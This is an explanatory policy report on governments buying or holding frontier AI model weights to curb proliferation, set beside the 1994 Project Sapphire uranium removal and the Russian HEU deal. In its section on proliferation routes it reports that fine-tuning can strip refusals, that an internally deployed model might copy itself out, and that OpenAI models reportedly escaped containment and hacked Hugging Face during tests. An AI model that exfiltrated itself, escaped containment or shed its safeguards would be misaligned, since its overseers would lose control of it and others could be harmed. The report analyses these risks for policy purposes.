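# Government purchase or custody of frontier AI model weights to reduce proliferation risk

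## What would a government buy or hold, and which risks would that reduce?

A government that feared the theft, leak or sale of a frontier AI model could try to buy the model's weights or take custody of them. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with the weights file and enough computing power can run the model. A frontier model is one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. The purchase or custody would aim to limit proliferation, the spread of a dangerous capability to more holders. The United States bought weapons-grade uranium from Kazakhstan in 1994 for the same reason.

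Nobody appears to have published a full proposal for a government to buy an AI model in the way uranium was bought. Policy writers have proposed licences, security standards, emergency plans and public shareholdings for AI companies, but none of these covers such a purchase.

### The file, and what it takes to run it

A large language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) is stored as a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model predicts its training text well. After that the weights stay fixed, and the model produces an answer by converting the user's words to numbers and combining them with the weights through many multiplications and additions. Each ability, such as planning an attack on a power grid, depends on weights throughout the file, so a government cannot buy only the dangerous part.

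RAND (2024), the American research organisation behind the most widely used scale of security for model weights, singled out weights because they are the product of everything that went into training: the computing power, the data and the developer's algorithmic improvements. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. Someone who steals the weights avoids those costs. According to RAND, the thief then needs only the computing power to run the model, which it put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words), and the architecture, the plan by which the weights fit together. An engineer could leak the architecture from memory, and an attacker might even infer it from the weights.

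A model with one trillion weights takes up one terabyte at one byte per weight, or two terabytes at two bytes per weight. A portable drive that holds several terabytes fits in a coat pocket. Sending one terabyte (eight trillion bits) over a connection of one gigabit per second takes 8,000 seconds, a little over two hours. Limiting the connection to one megabit per second stretches the same transfer to about 93 days, which explains why RAND lists hardware limits on output among its stronger protections. The experts it interviewed disagreed strongly about that measure. Some thought it extremely useful, while others thought it ineffective and severely damaging to legitimate use.

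Running the model takes more equipment than storing it. A chip such as Nvidia's H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a one-terabyte model needs thirteen of them to hold its weights and some more to run. That rules out most hobbyists, but not a mid-sized company, a university, or a criminal group that can rent servers under a false name.

Whoever has the weights also escapes most of the developer's safeguards. A company that serves a model over the internet filters questions and answers and watches for suspicious accounts, but these safeguards run on its own servers and aren't part of the weights. The company also trains the model to refuse certain requests. Those refusals are part of the weights, but more training can remove them. Fine-tuning, which continues the training on a small set of chosen examples, costs a tiny fraction of the original training. If the examples show the model complying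 with requests it used to refuse, the refusals weaken. Developers themselves make versions with fewer restrictions. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on the security of models that companies use internally, describes "helpful-only" versions, which lack model-level safeguards and are commonly used by staff for testing. It also cites GPT-5.4 Cyber, a version that OpenAI fine-tuned for more cyber capability and fewer restrictions and offers to vetted defenders.

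A developer has several sets of weights it could sell: the released model, the helpful-only version, versions that researchers trained to misbehave so that they could study the misbehaviour, and perhaps a stronger model that nobody outside the company has seen. A contract that covered only the released model would leave out the weights a thief would most want.

### How a dangerous model reaches more holders

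Outsiders can steal a model's weights. RAND catalogued 38 ways to do so, including exploiting unpatched software, bribing staff and armed break-ins, and found that attackers had already used the vast majority of them in the real world. Government custody reduces this risk only if the government guards the weights better than the developer did and no worse-guarded copy remains elsewhere.

RAND's experts disagreed about much else, but they generally agreed that theft of model weights by insiders was a significant risk. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer on charges of stealing AI trade secrets, a broader category than weights, and sharing them with two Chinese companies (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). RAND also counts at least one case, arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models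 of its time leaked irreversibly, and points to a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in 2024. Government custody would replace company insiders with government ones, so it would reduce the risk mainly if fewer people had access. Some of RAND's experts wanted that number in the low tens.

The insider could also be the model itself. *Closing the AI Security Gap* warns that an internally deployed model might try to copy itself out of the company's systems. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* reported that in July 2026 OpenAI models broke out of containment during internal tests and hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hacking another company differs from a model copying out its own weights, but the incident makes that risk harder to dismiss.

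A holder of the weights can sell them, for example to a foreign state or to a buyer in a bankruptcy. Less extreme transfers are a normal part of business. RAND lists on-premises deployment, where a separate organisation runs the model independently, as one of the five settings in which weights need protection. A government purchase works most directly against the risk of sale, because the government outbids the other buyer and binds the seller not to sell again.

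A developer can also release the weights deliberately. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, and RUSI's *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026) explains that anyone can then run, fine-tune or inspect the model. Once the weights are published, the developer has lost control of them, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, and RAND sees no value in securing particular copies. A purchase therefore has to come before the release. It would also conflict with the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, which recommends that American developers publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations, in return for antitrust protection when they cooperate on security.

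Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another to reproduce some of its abilities, doesn't require a copy of the weights. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale. According to the agencies, as reported in eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), the companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Anthropic had earlier attributed more than 16 million exchanges, through some 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three of the six. China's commerce ministry rejected the accusation and called distillation a neutral and widely used technique. It is uncertain how much ability a company gains through distillation. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued that the abilities of distilled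 models may not hold up over time, according to Axios. Custody would reduce this risk only if it ended public access, because guarding the data centre doesn't stop customers, real or fraudulent, from sending questions to the model.

The last risk is that somebody else independently builds an equally capable model, which custody does nothing to prevent. Transformer describes the alarm in Washington in July 2026 over Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot that still trailed the American frontier, and notes that nobody knows how much of it came from distillation and how much from its developers' own ingenuity. Hardware held Chinese developers back. DeepSeek's chief executive told investors that he needed 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model and that Huawei could give him 16,000. Locking up one company's weights would help only until others caught up, and how long that takes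 depends on their chips, talent and money, which the purchase wouldn't change.

### How well developers guard weights now

Custody makes most sense when the present holder cannot protect the weights from the attackers likely to want them. RAND's scale of five security levels offers a way to judge this, because each level is defined by the attacker that a system at that level should be able to thwart.

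| Level | Attacker the system should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs: hobbyist hackers, and experienced ones attacking at random |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate-effort or untargeted attempts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state cyber agencies, which can mount more than 100 of them a year |
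| SL5 | The handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority |

The number of independent security layers required doubles at each level, from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. At SL5, the weights are kept on a network isolated from the outside world except when they are in production use. RAND wrote in 2024 that achieving this was "currently not possible" and would probably take help from the national security community. The experts agreed less about the upper end of the scale than the lower. Some thought the SL3 measures would suffice against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

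No official body seems to have rated the frontier companies on this scale, so the available ratings are individual judgements. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the companies at roughly SL3. It credits Anthropic with some progress beyond that because the company allows only approved programs to run, which is an SL4 measure, and limits outgoing bandwidth, although it does this in the network and SL4 requires it in hardware. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, guessed a little lower, with most frontier labs just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. Both estimates are hard to check. Brundage et al. (2026) write that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether developers' safety and security claims are accurate.

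There is also some evidence of carelessness. In April 2026 an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model restricted to selected users, on the day the restricted programme launched. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, which recounts the episode, does not report a theft of weights, but a company's failure to keep track of who is using its most sensitive model is a reason to doubt that it can keep the weights secure.

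If these estimates are about right, a frontier developer can probably keep out criminals, but nearly every holder of weights today, including the rich and careful ones, is weakly secured against a determined state. Whether that calls for government custody depends partly on why companies don't secure their weights further. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* argued that SL3 suited the models of its day, since criminals might steal weights and then publish them, and that real assurance would take SL5. But it advised even a safety-minded company not to go to SL5 alone, because the company would face pressure from less careful rivals close behind it. That is a decent argument for a government role, since a state could pay for the protection or require it of everyone, and either would reduce the competitive disadvantage of being careful.

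### What the government could take

A government could take title to model weights (legal ownership), custody of them (possessing and guarding them), or both. A separate question is who can still run the model, which hardly arises with uranium in a vault. The arrangements below are ordered roughly from least to most intrusive. Escrow and payment for not releasing weights are extensions of familiar commercial arrangements, and AI policy writers have not worked them out as schemes.

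| Arrangement | Title | Possession | Who can run the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment for not releasing | Developer | Developer | Developer, and customers through its service |
| Escrow | Developer | A neutral agent, alone or alongside the developer | Developer if it keeps a working copy; otherwise nobody until agreed conditions arise |
| Custody in place | Developer | Developer's site, under government guard or government-run security | Developer, within the government's security rules |
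| Purchase of a copy | Government for its copy, developer for the rest | Both | Both |
| Exclusive purchase | Government | Government | Government, and anyone it permits |
| Purchase of the company | The company, which the government owns | The company | Whoever the government allows |

A government could pay a developer not to publish model weights it had planned to release. This would reduce only the risk from deliberate publication. The weights would still be an attractive target for theft, and the payment alone wouldn't make them any better protected, so the government would want the contract to include security requirements.

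Escrow comes from the software trade, where a third party holds a supplier's source code to protect the buyer if the supplier goes bankrupt. If an AI developer keeps a working copy of its weights, the escrow agent's copy is one more that could be stolen. If the agent holds the only copy, the weights may be safer, but the developer has no product. A compromise would leave the encrypted weights with the developer and split the decryption key, so that neither party could unlock them alone. That would protect a model in storage, but a model that is serving customers has to be decrypted somewhere.

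Under in-place custody, the weights stay in the data centres that already run the model. The government supplies guards, vetting, network defence and perhaps the whole security operation, while the company keeps serving customers. This fits RAND's remark that SL5 will probably need help from the national security community, and it avoids moving the model into a government data centre that may not exist. Distillation remains possible because customers can still use the model, and some insider risk remains because engineers still need to work on it.

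Buying a copy of the weights would increase proliferation risk, because it closes none of the routes by which the weights could spread and adds another holder. In some respects, it requires less of the developer than custody in place does. A government might still have good reasons to buy a copy. It could test the model for dangerous abilities, or use it to find weaknesses in its own networks before an attacker with a similar model did. These are reasons of defence and intelligence, not nonproliferation.

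Exclusive purchase most closely resembles the Kazakhstan deal. The government receives the weights and the seller deletes every other copy, including those on training machines, in research, in internal use, behind the public service and on customers' premises. The government can't confirm deletion by physical measurement, as it can confirm a delivery of metal by weighing it. If the seller does delete every other copy and the government does not offer the model to the public, the purchase prevents resale, publication and further distillation, though the weights could still be stolen or leaked from the government's own site. The seller also keeps its knowledge, and if it still has its data, code and chips, it could train a similar model unless the contract forbade it.

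Buying the company would solve that last problem only in part, because engineers can resign. The government would also acquire much that has nothing to do with proliferation, from office leases to consumer products. A minority shareholding should not be put in this category, because the government would own shares while the company kept both title to the weights and possession of them.

### Where the idea stands in AI policy writing

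AI policy writing has used the language of nonproliferation for some years, mostly to describe rules. LawAI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (2024) describes a regime in which the US government would license the hardware for frontier systems, their creation, and their dissemination, and calls the last of these "AI Proliferation". NTIA's *Policy Approaches*, from the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, considers prohibitions on the wide distribution of certain weights, export controls, and licences for firms that receive access. All of these measures regulate private holders but leave the weights in their possession.

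Writers who borrow more closely from nuclear practice tend to treat chips as the counterpart of uranium. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It would give the most advanced chips unique identifiers and a registry, then add a chain of custody and random audits. Chips are a sensible choice because they are physical objects that inspectors can count, and each can be in only one place at a time.

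Work on emergency preparedness comes closest to the risk that a purchase would address. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines how the US government would cope with three emergencies: an AI system that escapes human control, a foreign actor that steals the weights of a powerful model, and users who get round a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. Government custody is most directly relevant to theft. It would do little about the weapons case, because those users need only an account, and its effect on loss of control would depend on whether the government ran the model more carefully than the company had. The paper calls for weights to be protected before sufficiently capable systems exist, because a leak or theft could badly undermine any later response. It would have government ensure that protection, but taking over the weights is not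 among its ten recommendations. A later RAND report on compliance sketches four approaches that also leave the developer in possession of the weights: government-enforced standards, government authorisation of developers for federal use, certification by an industry consortium, and self-regulation with closer government help.

Other writers start from control of the companies. Some have advocated or predicted full nationalisation for a while, and Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues for it on the ground that a weapon of mass destruction does not belong in the hands of oligarchs. OpenAI's Sam Altman has said that building human-level AI might be better as a government project, but that this did not seem very likely on the current trajectory, according to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*. People who expect something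 gentler speak of "soft nationalization", in which the government adds oversight, security requirements and limits on customers one at a time, until it has the control it wants without owning the company. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, thinks this process has already begun, through equity stakes, subsidies, procurement and export controls. Custody in place would fit into it, but exclusive purchase would not, because it transfers the weights, which soft nationalisation leaves in private hands.

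Public ownership of AI companies became a political issue in 2026, for reasons that had little to do with theft. Buntz (2026), in *Trump’s AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder*, reports that President Trump said his team would look into having AI companies give the public an ownership stake, and that Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50 percent tax on the largest AI firms, payable in stock. Wu (2026), in *Scaling Sovereign Wealth*, asks which forms of ownership redistribute AI's economic gains and which strengthen public oversight. OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the government 5 percent of its equity, as Kalash notes. That stake would entitle the public to a share of the profits, but the government would have about as much say over where the weights are stored as any other small shareholder.

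## How did the United States remove Kazakhstan's uranium in 1994?

In November 1994 the US Air Force flew roughly 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium (HEU) out of a factory in eastern Kazakhstan, in an operation code-named Project Sapphire. The seller kept none of the known stock, as in an exclusive purchase of model weights. Natural uranium contains less than 1 percent uranium-235, the form that sustains the chain reaction in a bomb. Uranium with at least 20 percent counts as highly enriched, and weapons typically use about 90 percent. Raising that percentage takes rare and expensive equipment, so a thief who stole the Kazakh stock would have skipped the hardest step in making a bomb.

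### How the uranium came to light

The Ulba Metallurgical Plant in Ust-Kamenogorsk supplied almost half the fuel pellets for Soviet-designed power reactors. It also made HEU fuel for a secret submarine project called Alfa (Kassenova 2022, *Project Sapphire*). RFE/RL's *Project Sapphire* dates the end of the submarine work to 1981, while Tirpak's *Project Sapphire* (1995) has it continuing until the Soviet Union dissolved. Nobody collected the leftover fuel. By 1993, Ulba was almost bankrupt and its workers were going months without pay. Kazakhstan was also about to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons, which meant opening its plants to International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors.

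Kazakhstan's leaders decided to offer the uranium to the United States informally. Ulba's director, Vitaly Mette, a former submarine officer, left a message with the car mechanic of Andy Weber, a young diplomat at the US embassy. *Half a Ton of Uranium -- and a Long Flight*, a Washington Post account republished by neweurasia, describes what followed. Mette wanted to sell uranium but wouldn't say how enriched it was. Many people in the former Soviet republics were offering to sell fissile material that didn't exist, and many officials in Washington took this for another scam. Weber went hunting with Mette to win his trust, then told him that Washington needed to know the enrichment and the quantity. In December 1993 a colonel took Weber for a walk and handed him a slip of paper that read "U235; 90 percent; 600 kilos".

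Weber cabled Washington, but nothing happened for about a month. Kassenova suggests that officials were busy with Ukraine and North Korea and had no template for removing Soviet bomb material from a newly independent country. In January 1994 the cable came up as an afterthought at a White House meeting, where Ashton Carter, an assistant secretary of defense, volunteered to deal with it. He told Jeff Starr, a Pentagon official, to form a team from the agencies concerned. Carter wanted the uranium out within a month, but it took ten months.

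### Checking the goods

In February President Nazarbayev agreed to let an American expert take samples, on condition of utmost secrecy. Elwood Gift, an engineer from the US nuclear complex at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, flew to Ust-Kamenogorsk with Weber in March on tickets in false names. The building's door had what Weber called a "Civil War padlock". Inside, steel buckets and canisters of uranium sat on plywood, spaced about ten feet apart because too much HEU in one place can start a chain reaction. The plant kept its inventory entirely on paper, said Alex Riedy, the Oak Ridge engineer who later led the repackaging, in The Moscow Times' *How U.S. Tackled Uranium Transfer*.

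Gift and Weber took eight samples from a few randomly chosen containers. Ulba's analysts measured four of them on site, and Oak Ridge then tested all eight. *Analysis of HEU Samples from the Ulba Metallurgical Plant* (Gift, 1994) reports an average of 89.62 percent uranium-235, which agreed with the plant's declarations to within 0.7 percentage points. The samples contained less than 15 grams of uranium in total. That was enough to identify the material, but determining how much there was required opening every container.

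### Why the team didn't guard it where it lay

Starr's team first considered leaving the uranium at Ulba under better security. Tirpak reports that the team quickly rejected this because the improvements would be very expensive and Kazakhstan couldn't afford the upkeep, so the United States would have had to keep paying. Starr added that "there would always be some [US] uncertainty about how secure it was." In an interview for the Manassas Journal Messenger's *U.S. team assesses unsafe fuel from ex-Soviet country*, he gave a slightly different account, in which better guarding was the "cheap option" and the team ruled it out because of Kazakhstan's uncertain political future. Guarding may have looked cheap compared with an airlift but expensive over twenty years. The uncertainty seems the weightier objection, because spending more on fences and guards couldn't settle who would be running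 Kazakhstan, or the plant, a decade later.

Starr acknowledged that the Kazakhs had locks, gates and militiamen with dogs, but thought these wouldn't stop a determined terrorist team or well-armed criminals. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing* (1994), Defense Secretary William Perry told reporters that Kazakhstan was "guarding this material properly", though at great cost to itself. Perry may have been speaking diplomatically because the Kazakh ambassador was beside him, and the padlock and paper records fit Starr's account better.

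The evidence that anyone was trying to get the uranium is weaker. Weber and Gift found crates at Ulba labelled for shipment to Iran. Workers said the crates held no weapons-grade uranium, and nobody confirmed the contents. Starr mentioned information suggesting that Iran knew about the plant, but Perry said he knew of no attempt to target the stock. The Americans acted because the threat was plausible, without proof that any particular party was trying to steal the uranium.

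Oak Ridge, by contrast, already had vaults, guards and a large HEU stockpile at its Y-12 plant. Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary said the Kazakh material amounted to 0.11 percent of what the site could hold and needed no additional staff. Removing it therefore took a single operation, while leaving it in place would have meant open-ended expense and doubt about its security.

### Washington, Moscow and Tennessee

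The obvious source of money was the Nunn-Lugar programme, which Congress had authorised in 1991 to help former Soviet states secure and destroy their weapons. The law didn't specifically allow the Pentagon to buy nuclear material and bring it to the United States, so each request for funds required long consultations with lawyers. Laura Holgate, who worked on the project at the Pentagon, called the bureaucracy "appalling". Accounts differ on who paid for what. According to Kassenova, the Defense and Energy departments covered their own costs and the State Department reimbursed Ulba for the uranium. Starr remembered that Nunn-Lugar paid the uranium's market value.

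Bringing so much nuclear material to an American site required an environmental assessment, which by law would become public, so Starr's team left out the material's amount and chemistry. Tennessee was also in the middle of an election, and the Energy Department feared that a candidate would make an issue of foreign uranium arriving at Oak Ridge. O'Leary briefed the candidates and state officials in August, and none of them leaked the information.

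Dealing with Russia was more delicate, because it had inherited nearly all of the Soviet nuclear complex and might claim the uranium, and the aircraft would need to cross its airspace. But Kazakhstan wanted a deal with the United States alone, and American officials worried that a corrupt Russian official might sell information about the transfer. Some people in Washington would have preferred that Russia take the material back. The first approach went to a low-level official at Minatom, the Russian nuclear ministry, who asked for a "cut" of the proceeds. Vice President Al Gore then sent the Russian prime minister, Viktor Chernomyrdin, a letter that US officials had worded to avoid asking permission. Nazarbayev telephoned President Yeltsin, who promised not to interfere.

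By June Moscow had dropped the matter. *Political Aspects of Kazakhstan's Nuclear Policies* (Laumulin, 1995) reports that Kazakh ministers later said Russia had declined to buy the uranium, calling it "nuclear waste". After the deal became public, a Minatom spokesman claimed that Ulba could have held only 194.4 kilograms. Laumulin, a researcher at a Kazakh state institute, thought Moscow was trying to save face.

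### Six weeks in Ust-Kamenogorsk

President Clinton approved the mission on 7 October 1994. The military's declassified *Project Sapphire After Action Report* lists a team of 31: 25 Oak Ridge technicians, a communications specialist, a doctor, and four people from the Pentagon's On-Site Inspection Agency, most of them interpreters. Three C-5s, the Air Force's largest transport planes, carried the team and its equipment to Ust-Kamenogorsk. The team began repacking the uranium on 14 October and worked twelve hours a day, six days a week.

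The uranium came as metal chunks, oxide pellets, rods of uranium-beryllium alloy, contaminated graphite and assorted residues. Technicians handled it through gloves built into sealed boxes, analysed it, baked the damp material dry and packed it into quart-size cans, which went into 55-gallon drums. Beryllium made this harder because it is toxic and too much of it in a package could have helped to set off a chain reaction. Its concentration also varied from batch to batch, so the team couldn't use one calculation for the whole stock. By 11 November the team had emptied 1,032 containers and filled 448 drums.

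The team was less good at keeping secrets. Members let slip sensitive details in calls home, some of them over the local telephone system, and discussed classified technical matters at the hotel within earshot of foreigners. The team had no secure line to the US embassy in Almaty, so it sent carefully worded status reports over open lines. In the report that describes these lapses, a military officer says the team leader performed like an inexperienced junior officer. Tirpak points out that the drums made the uranium safe to handle without special equipment, which also made it easier to steal.

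Blizzards, mechanical faults and outdated forecasts then kept the aircraft in Turkey for days, and military staff couldn't explain why only three of the five planes they had ordered were there. When the first plane arrived, a convoy of trucks left Ulba at 3 a.m. and slid along black ice to the airport, where workers cleared the runway with a jet engine mounted on a truck. Half the uranium left on 20 November and the rest on the 21st. The planes flew about 20 hours to Delaware, refuelling in the air, and unmarked government trucks took the drums on to Tennessee. The last drums arrived on the morning of 23 November, and the administration announced the operation the same day.

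The HEU was to stay at Y-12 only temporarily. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Finding of No Significant Impact for the Disposition of Highly Enriched Uranium* (1995) describes a plan to blend it with low-enriched uranium to make material for commercial reactor fuel. Anyone who wanted to use the blended uranium in a bomb would have to enrich it again. Babcock & Wilcox got the blending contract, and the proceeds from selling the fuel were to go to the US Treasury, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Ulba Metallurgical Plant*.

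### How much uranium was it?

The published quantities differ partly because they measure different things. The drums held about 2,200 kilograms of material, but much of that was beryllium. The plant had declared that the samples containing beryllium were only about 8 to 28 percent uranium. The Nuclear Threat Initiative puts the highly enriched uranium at 581 kilograms, which officials presumably rounded to "about 600".

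The After Action Report gives roughly 600 kilograms as the weight of the uranium-235 alone, which is more than the Nuclear Threat Initiative's total of 581 kilograms for all the HEU. At the enrichment that Gift measured, 581 kilograms of HEU contains about 521 kilograms of uranium-235. Laumulin's figure of 558 kilograms of uranium-235 would imply some 623 kilograms of HEU, 42 more than the Nuclear Threat Initiative's total. Perry estimated that 600 kilograms would make more than 20 bombs, or at most 30 kilograms per bomb, so the public figures differ by more than one bomb's worth of material, even though Americans repacked the stock by hand.

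Ulba's own records were also inaccurate. The team removed more highly enriched uranium than the plant had declared, according to Transitions Online's *The Changing Nuclear Threat*. The error caused the Americans no problems because they emptied the warehouse.

### What Kazakhstan got for it

At the news conference, a reporter asked whether Kazakhstan had sold the uranium or donated it, and got no direct answer. The U.S. Department of Energy (1995) later called the transfer a purchase. Officials didn't publish the price, and estimates range from $10 million to several hundred million. The two highest estimates come from press reports at the time, Time's *Arms Control* and the Los Angeles Times' *Secret Operation Safeguarded Uranium*.

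| Source | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Threat Initiative | $10–20 million | Cash and goods |
| Laumulin | $15–30 million | The whole deal |
| neweurasia | About $27 million | Payment for the uranium |
| Manassas Journal Messenger | Market value, undisclosed, plus $20 million | The uranium, plus an aid package |
| Time | About $100 million | Cash and other assistance |
| Los Angeles Times | Several hundred million dollars | Compensation, not itemised |

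The lower figures are roughly compatible if some include the aid package and others leave part of it out. The highest may include American aid that had little to do with Ulba. In February 1994 Clinton had announced, without mentioning uranium, that total aid to Kazakhstan would triple to $311 million. A total below $30 million seems most likely. At $27 million, the United States paid a little over $1 million per potential bomb. The operation cost about $7 million more, according to Time.

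Kazakhstan wanted more than the uranium's market value. "You're giving me what I already have," a Kazakh official told Starr, and the United States responded with an aid package that included help with export controls, patrol boats for the Caspian and a programme to find work for nuclear employees. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's list of goods delivered by August 1997 is more modest: 102 computers, 80 printers, 20 Nikon cameras, eight pursuit vehicles, four buses and medical supplies. Serious talks over the package began only after the uranium had reached Tennessee, so Kazakhstan gave up its only leverage first and trusted the Americans to treat it fairly afterwards.

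American officials told the Los Angeles Times that they were withholding the price for fear of setting a "floor" for other negotiations. Later sellers of nuclear material could have treated a published price as a minimum. Starr gave another reason, that Kazakhstan had asked for secrecy, and Laumulin suspected that both governments wanted Russia to know as little as possible. All three explanations could be true, but only the first would apply to every purchase of this kind.

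### The conditions that made it work

Kassenova attributes the removal's success to Kazakhstan's decision to do without nuclear weapons, Russia's indifference, Washington's willingness to improvise and, above all, trust between the Kazakh and US governments. The record also supports a more practical list of six conditions that a buyer of model weights could check before signing an agreement.

Kazakhstan was a willing seller that held the whole stock of uranium, approached the United States first, and faced no serious rival claim once Russia had stood aside. A government considering a purchase of model weights would need to check whether one party controls every copy, wants to sell, and can do so without anyone else's consent.

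The uranium was also a physical material, so moving it to Tennessee removed it from Kazakhstan. Clearing the warehouse ensured that none was left there, even though the inventory was wrong. It didn't rule out uranium in other buildings, and Perry said, "I cannot state categorically that there is no other such source anywhere else." Weights can be copied, so a buyer would need some way to confirm that the seller had kept no copies, either at the site it handed over or anywhere else.

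Kazakhstan gave up very little by selling the uranium, because it had no use for it at home. The submarine project had ended, the government had chosen not to build weapons, and guarding the stock was a burden on a poor country. Applying the comparison to an AI developer requires estimating how much income, research or military advantage it would lose by giving up the model.

Kazakhstan also couldn't quickly make more enriched uranium. The Ulba plant made fuel from uranium that had been enriched in Russia. In 1992 Russian officials told the US embassy in Moscow that the Central Asian republics couldn't produce weapons-grade material, according to a cable published by the National Security Archive (2014). A government buying model weights would need to estimate how long the seller would take to train an equivalent model with the staff, data and chips it keeps.

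The United States had a secure destination for the uranium before the first plane took off. Y-12 already guarded far more highly enriched uranium than Kazakhstan had, and it had recently opened to IAEA inspection. A government that wants to hold model weights should likewise be able to name a facility that already exists and protects them better than the seller does.

Finally, the operation only had to stay secret until the drums were inside Y-12. About fourteen months passed between Mette's approach and the announcement. In that time the plan survived indiscreet technicians, a growing circle of officials and, on the last day, television networks that had found out and agreed to wait. The same approach would work for model weights only if there were also a point after which secrecy no longer mattered, and if it came soon enough for people to keep quiet until then.

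## What happened when governments bought from other kinds of seller?

Kazakhstan handed over its whole known stock at once. Russia sold the United States part of a much larger stock and delivered it over twenty years. In Afghanistan, the CIA tried to buy missiles back from commanders who had other buyers. From 1946 to 1964, the US government legally owned all fissile material in the country (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction), including material in private companies' plants.

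### Diluting and pricing Russia's warhead uranium

In October 1991 Thomas Neff, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suggested in the New York Times that the United States buy uranium from scrapped Soviet warheads and use it in power stations. Pavlov and Rybachenkov, two former Russian officials, recall in *The U.S.-Russian Uranium Deal* that Moscow liked the prospect of billions of dollars in hard currency when state funding for its nuclear industry was shrinking fast. Washington doubted that the Soviet arsenal was safe. The two governments signed the HEU Purchase Agreement on 18 February 1993. Russia would dilute 500 tonnes of weapons-grade uranium, enough for about 20,000 warheads, and deliver the resulting reactor fuel over twenty years. USEC, a corporation that the US government owned until 1998, would buy the fuel from Tenex, the export arm of Russia's atomic energy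 ministry.

The United States never took custody of the weapons-grade uranium, because Russia insisted on diluting it at home to keep its exact composition secret. *Energy from Bombs* (Timbie 2004), an account by a State Department official, reports that in a normal year Russian plants mixed 30 tonnes of uranium at 90 percent uranium-235 with 885 tonnes at 1.5 percent, which made 915 tonnes at 4.4 percent. Russia couldn't use natural uranium for the mixing, because the fuel would then have contained too much of two other uranium isotopes that cause trouble in reactors and fuel plants. It had to enrich old waste uranium instead, which took almost three-quarters as much enrichment work as the finished fuel contained. This was a wasteful way to make fuel, and Timbie says it made sense only as a way to get rid of bomb material.

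Power companies usually buy natural uranium and its enrichment separately, so the fuel had two prices. Enrichment, which the industry measures in separative work units (SWU), accounted for about two-thirds of the value. In May 1993 the negotiators settled the last open term, a price of $82.10 per SWU. The 500 tonnes represented about 92 million SWU, or roughly $7.5 billion. *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2000), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, put Russia's expected income at about $12 billion, including some $4 billion for the natural uranium.

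The $82.10 price applied only to the first year of deliveries, 1995. After that, USEC and Tenex were to agree a new price every October. If they failed, the old price would hold for one more year, but the contract had no provision for a second failure. In 1996 they fixed prices for five years, rising with US inflation to about $90 in 2001. Market prices fell during that period, so USEC paid more for Russian fuel while earning less on its new sales. When the five years ended, USEC refused to order any fuel for 2002 until it had a new contract, according to the Arms Control Association. The two companies then agreed on a discount from published market prices, averaged over three years to smooth out swings. They also agreed to review the formula if necessary, so that Russia would receive at least $7.5 billion by 2013. The US government approved this only after USEC had promised to build a modern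 enrichment plant, a project unrelated to the Russian warheads.

USEC and the White House put the finished programme at $8 billion, according to *Final Shipment Completes Megatons to Megawatts Program* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2013). Pavlov and Rybachenkov give a preliminary figure of up to $17 billion for Russia's revenue. Much of the gap probably comes from the natural uranium, which Russia sold mostly to other companies. These totals equal $16,000 to $34,000 per kilogram of weapons-grade uranium. If the estimate of $27 million for Kazakhstan's uranium is right, that stock cost about $45,000 per kilogram. The prices are fairly close because power stations would buy the diluted product, so both deals could use the fuel market as a guide. Electricity customers also paid for most of the Russian purchase, so Congress did not have to finance it every year.

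### Why the deliveries kept stopping

The fuel market also caused most of the trouble. In 1991 Soviet uranium sold in the United States for up to 70 percent less than American uranium. Fletcher Newton, then a lawyer for the trader Oren Benton, explains in the CNDSI Oral History Project's *Interview with Fletcher Newton* (2026) that Benton borrowed uranium from American power companies, sold it at, say, $17 a pound, and later replaced it with Soviet uranium that cost him $14. His sales pushed the price down further. American producers and a union of enrichment workers filed an anti-dumping complaint, and in June 1992 the Commerce Department began requiring a deposit of 116 percent of the value of any Russian uranium entering the country. That summer the State Department opened talks to buy 500 tonnes of Russian uranium.

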